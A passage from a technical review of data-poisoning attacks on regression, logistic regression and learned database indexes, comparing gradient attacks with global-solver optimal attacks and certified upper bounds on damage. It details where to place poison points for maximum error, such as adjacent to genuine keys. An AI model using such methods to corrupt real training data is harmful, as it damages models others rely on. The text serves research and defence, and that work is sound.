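| Houses | 20% | 0.0277 | 0.0290 | 4.9% | 884 → 1,312 |
| Medical | 4% | 0.0038 | 0.0040 | 4.2% | 1,717 → 2,038 |
| Medical | 20% | 0.0251 | 0.0253 | 0.9% | 2,080 → 2,582 |

On unseen test records the increases were similar, at 4% to 6% for the houses. They were much larger when the researchers set the ridge penalty to a weaker value of 0.1 instead of choosing it by cross-validation, because a strong penalty reduces the difference between a mediocre attack and a good one. With the weaker penalty on the house data, the new attack did 22% more damage to the training records at 4% poison and 36% more at 20%. It did 11% to 31% more damage to the test records.

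Guedes-Ayala and colleagues did not run the gradient attack of Jagielski and colleagues, so these percentages come on top of an unstated gain over it. The absolute figures are not comparable either, because the 2018 attacker could also use impossible combinations of categories and change the responses. If the clean MSE of ridge regression on the house data was close to LASSO's, the best 2018 attack reached about 0.14, five times the highest figure in the table. The limits on what an attacker may insert probably matter more here than how well the attacker optimizes.

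Global solvers need finite limits on every unknown, and the 2025 paper includes a theorem that supplies them for the weights and the bias. The theorem is wrong as printed. It assumes that the bias equals the average response, which is true only if every feature has an average of zero. In the line example with a bias, a negligible penalty and a poisoning point at $(1, 0)$, the fitted bias is 0.33, but the theorem's lower limit is 0.6. The limit on the weights uses the largest singular value of the clean data in the theorem but the smallest in the proof. With two or more fully encoded categorical features, the smallest is zero, so the proof's version would force every weight to be zero. The printed optimality conditions also contain $\lambda w$ where the penalty gives $2\lambda w$. If the solver used these limits on the weights and bias, it may have excluded the model that the learner would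 train. The test errors come from models fitted to the poisoned data, so they should still be valid.

### A ceiling for logistic regression

*A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026) focuses on the most damage an attack can do. The attacker adds points with fixed labels and chooses their features, each between 0 and 1, to maximize the logistic loss on the clean training data.

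A crude upper bound on the loss an attack can cause takes almost no computation. The learner could always set every weight to zero, which gives each class a probability of one half and each example a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The trained model must do at least as well on the whole training set of $N$ points, so its total loss on the clean points can't exceed $N \ln 2$. For Biopsy, a set of breast cancer records with 205 clean training points and 10 poisoned ones, the bound is 149. The best attack the researchers found reached a loss of 45.6.

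To lower the ceiling, they rewrote the optimality conditions. Let $\theta_i$ be the model's output for example $i$, with the sign chosen so that a positive value means a wrong prediction. The loss is $\phi(\theta_i) = \ln(1 + e^{\theta_i})$. The optimality conditions contain its slope, the sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-\theta_i})$, which is awkward for a solver because it is a curved equation. The rewriting has three steps:

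1. Replace each sigmoid with a new unknown $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1.
2. Force $\alpha_i$ to equal the sigmoid by means of a convex inequality. With $\phi^*(\alpha) = \alpha\ln\alpha + (1-\alpha)\ln(1-\alpha)$, the quantity $\phi(\theta) + \phi^*(\alpha) - \alpha\theta$ is never negative, and it is zero only when $\alpha$ is the sigmoid of $\theta$. At $\theta = 0$, for instance, it is 0 for $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.37 for $\alpha = 0.9$. Requiring the sum over all examples to be at most zero therefore makes every term zero.
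3. Replace the product of $\alpha_k$ and the features of poisoning point $k$ with a single unknown vector $h_k$, which makes the optimality conditions linear.

In step 2, the optimality conditions turn the sum of the terms $\alpha_i\theta_i$ into $-2\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$, so the inequality becomes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\phi(\theta_i) + \phi^*(\alpha_i)\big] + 2\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2 \le 0.$$

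This constraint is convex, and the attacker's objective becomes concave, which makes it easy to maximize. The remaining difficulty is one equation per poisoning point, which requires $\alpha_k\theta_k$ to equal a sum of products of weights and entries of $h_k$. The rewritten problem has the same solutions as the original.

A global solver handles a product of two unknowns by allowing a range of values around it. The largest possible error is a quarter of the width of one unknown's range times the width of the other's, so the solver reduces the error by splitting the ranges. On Spambase, a set of 57 email features, $\theta_k$ had a range 353 wide and $\alpha_k$ could be anything from 0 to 1, so the error for a single poisoning point could at first be as large as 88. These ranges are so wide because the attacker can put a point anywhere in the box. Costa and colleagues tightened the limits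 on the weights considerably, but this hardly affected the poisoning points.

The experiments covered eight data sets at injection ratios of 5% to 20%, and the open-source solver SCIP had one hour per run. SCIP did not prove an attack optimal in any of the 128 runs. It improved on the crude ceiling in all 32 combinations of data set and injection ratio when given the rewritten problem, but never when given the original single-level problem. The gap in the table is the difference between the lowest ceiling and the loss of the best attack found, as a percentage of that loss.

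| Data set | Clean training points | Features | Gap at 5% poison | Gap at 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | 205 | 9 | 62% | 70% |
| Smarket (stock index) | 375 | 6 | 4% | 16% |
| Glass fragments | 64 | 9 | 9% | 28% |
| College | 234 | 17 | 23% | 27% |
| Orange juice purchases | 321 | 10 | 20% | 32% |
| Banknotes | 412 | 4 | 18% | 26% |
| Ionosphere (radar) | 106 | 33 | 18% | 23% |
| Spambase | 1,380 | 57 | 6% | 12% |

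A small gap can mean that the attack was effective or that the clean model was already poor. On Smarket the clean model is right only 51% of the time, so its loss is close to the ceiling before any attack. On Spambase the gap is small because the attack nearly ruined the model, lowering accuracy by 26 percentage points at 5% poison.

These gaps overstate how far the attacks fall short of the worst possible one, because the upper bound is loose. The researchers also ran a local solver from five random starting points, and on Spambase its average loss was about 908 at 5% poison and 998 at 20%. The best attacks SCIP found in an hour, on one of the same random splits of the data, reached 913 and 999. Global search therefore seems to have added little to repeated local search, which took 68 seconds or less. Even a certified optimum would apply only to the labels the researchers fixed, half in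 each class, and to loss rather than accuracy.

### Optimal poison in a database index

The best attack is easier to find when the model has one feature, as in a learned index. A database index finds the position of a key, such as a customer number, in a sorted list. A learned index replaces part of the usual search structure with models that predict the position from the key, often with a straight line for each short stretch of keys. The database then searches near the predicted position, so a larger error makes lookups slower.

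*Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (Sato, Aumüller and Matsui, 2026) studies attacks on a regression that predicts each key's rank in a sorted list. The attacker knows all the keys and inserts new ones, which must be whole numbers between the smallest and the largest. They can't choose an inserted key's response, because the response is its rank, but each inserted key raises the rank of every larger key by one. The attacker maximizes the MSE over all the keys, including the poisoned ones, instead of the loss on clean data.

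They proved that the best single poisoning key always lies right next to a genuine one. As the inserted key moves through a gap between two genuine keys, the error rises, falls, or falls and then rises, so it is highest at one end of the gap. With $n$ genuine keys, an attacker therefore has at most $2n-2$ positions to check. Kornaropoulos and colleagues had earlier used this rule without proof and inserted several keys greedily, adding the best single key at each step. They reported that the greedy method matched brute force in every data set they tried.

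Gradient ascent does not always find the worst possible attack. One example in the 2026 paper has seven keys: 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39.

| Inserted keys | MSE |
|---|---|
| None | 0.128 |
| 12 (best single key) | 0.298 |
| 12 and 10 (greedy) | 0.560 |
| 37 and 38 (best pair) | 0.602 |

The greedy attacker picks 12 first because it narrowly beats 37, by 0.2984 to 0.2977, and can't undo that choice. The resulting pair does 7% less damage than the best pair.

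Sato and colleagues also proved that in an optimal attack every inserted key is adjacent to a genuine key, directly or through a chain of other inserted keys. With five insertions among 50 keys spread over a range of 1,000, this cuts the number of candidate attacks from about 6 trillion to at most 88 million, few enough to check all of them. In 3,000 such cases with up to five inserted keys, the greedy attack always achieved at least 93.3% of the optimal MSE.

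For larger key sets, an upper bound on the MSE an attack can cause comes from letting the attacker insert duplicate keys and choose the poison after the slope is fixed. Normally the slope is fitted after the poison is chosen, and the same reversal gives the certified bounds for filtered SVMs. With 1,000 keys, the upper bound was at most 25% above the greedy attack's MSE and 3% above it on average. In tests with other numbers of keys, the greedy attack reached only 64% of the bound in the worst case. A third attack, which puts the poison next to the two end keys and in one block between them, did up to 16% more damage than the greedy attack.

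A defender who can tolerate a tenfold increase in MSE can also use the ceiling to compute how many keys outsiders may add before the error could exceed that limit. In the experiments, an injection ratio of 4% was sometimes enough to raise MSE tenfold, and at 20% the average lookup took up to 1.6 times as long.

### The fewest points that can produce a given model

The model-targeted attack that Suya and colleagues published in 2020 comes with a different kind of bound, a minimum number of poisoning points for reaching a chosen model. An argument of this kind needs only the learner's own objective. Suppose that the learner minimizes the total loss without a penalty, and that $p$ poisoning points make it choose the target weights $w_t$. Then no other weights $w$ can have a lower total loss on the clean and poisoned data together. If $L(w)$ is the total loss on the clean data, the poisoning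 points must make up the difference $L(w_t) - L(w)$, and each can contribute at most the largest value of $\ell(w; x, y) - \ell(w_t; x, y)$ in the feasible box. So

$$p \;\ge\; \frac{L(w_t) - L(w)}{\max_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(w; x, y) - \ell(w_t; x, y)\big]}$$

for every $w$ with a lower clean loss than $w_t$ and a positive denominator. The attacker or the defender can try many values of $w$ and keep the strongest bound.

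In the line example, suppose the attacker wants to halve the slope from 1 to 0.5. The most useful poisoning point is $(1, 0)$, and comparing the target with any slope $w$ between 0.5 and 1 gives a lower bound of $2.5\,(1.5 - w)/(w + 0.5)$ on the number of points needed. The bound is only 0.83 at the clean slope of 1, but it rises to 2.05 at $w = 0.6$ and approaches 2.5 as $w$ approaches 0.5. The attacker therefore needs at least three points. Three are enough, because two at $(1, 0)$ and one at about $(0.71, 0)$ give a slope of exactly 0.5, at a poisoning rate of 43%.

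With a single weight, this also limits the damage, since any slope below 0.5 also needs more than 2.5 points. With hundreds of weights, many different models do the same damage, so showing that one of them takes 200 poisoning points doesn't rule out another that takes 20. Costa and colleagues point out that the guarantees in the 2020 paper are about reaching a target as the number of points grows, not about the greatest loss a fixed number of points can cause.

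### Which gradient results understate the damage

The 2018 attack on ridge regression is the clearest case of gradient ascent falling short of the worst possible attack. On training sets of 300 records, local solvers usually beat it, and a better search then added 1% to 9% to the damage with a tuned regularization penalty, or up to 36% with a weak one. The true shortfall could be larger, since the better search is still a heuristic. No upper bound on the damage exists for problems of this size, and optimal attacks have been proven only for one poisoning point and a handful of features.

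For logistic regression, the upper bound on the gap between a good local attack and the worst possible attack ranges from 4% to 78% of the loss, on training sets of 64 to 1,380 examples. The local attack used several random starts, so these bounds don't cover a single run of gradient ascent like those in many published experiments.

Nobody has computed the optimal poison for the 2012 SVM attack on digits (784 features) or the 2015 attack on LASSO (114 features) at their published sizes. The reported error rates each come from a single attack, so a model that resisted that attack at the same poisoning rate could still be vulnerable to a better one.
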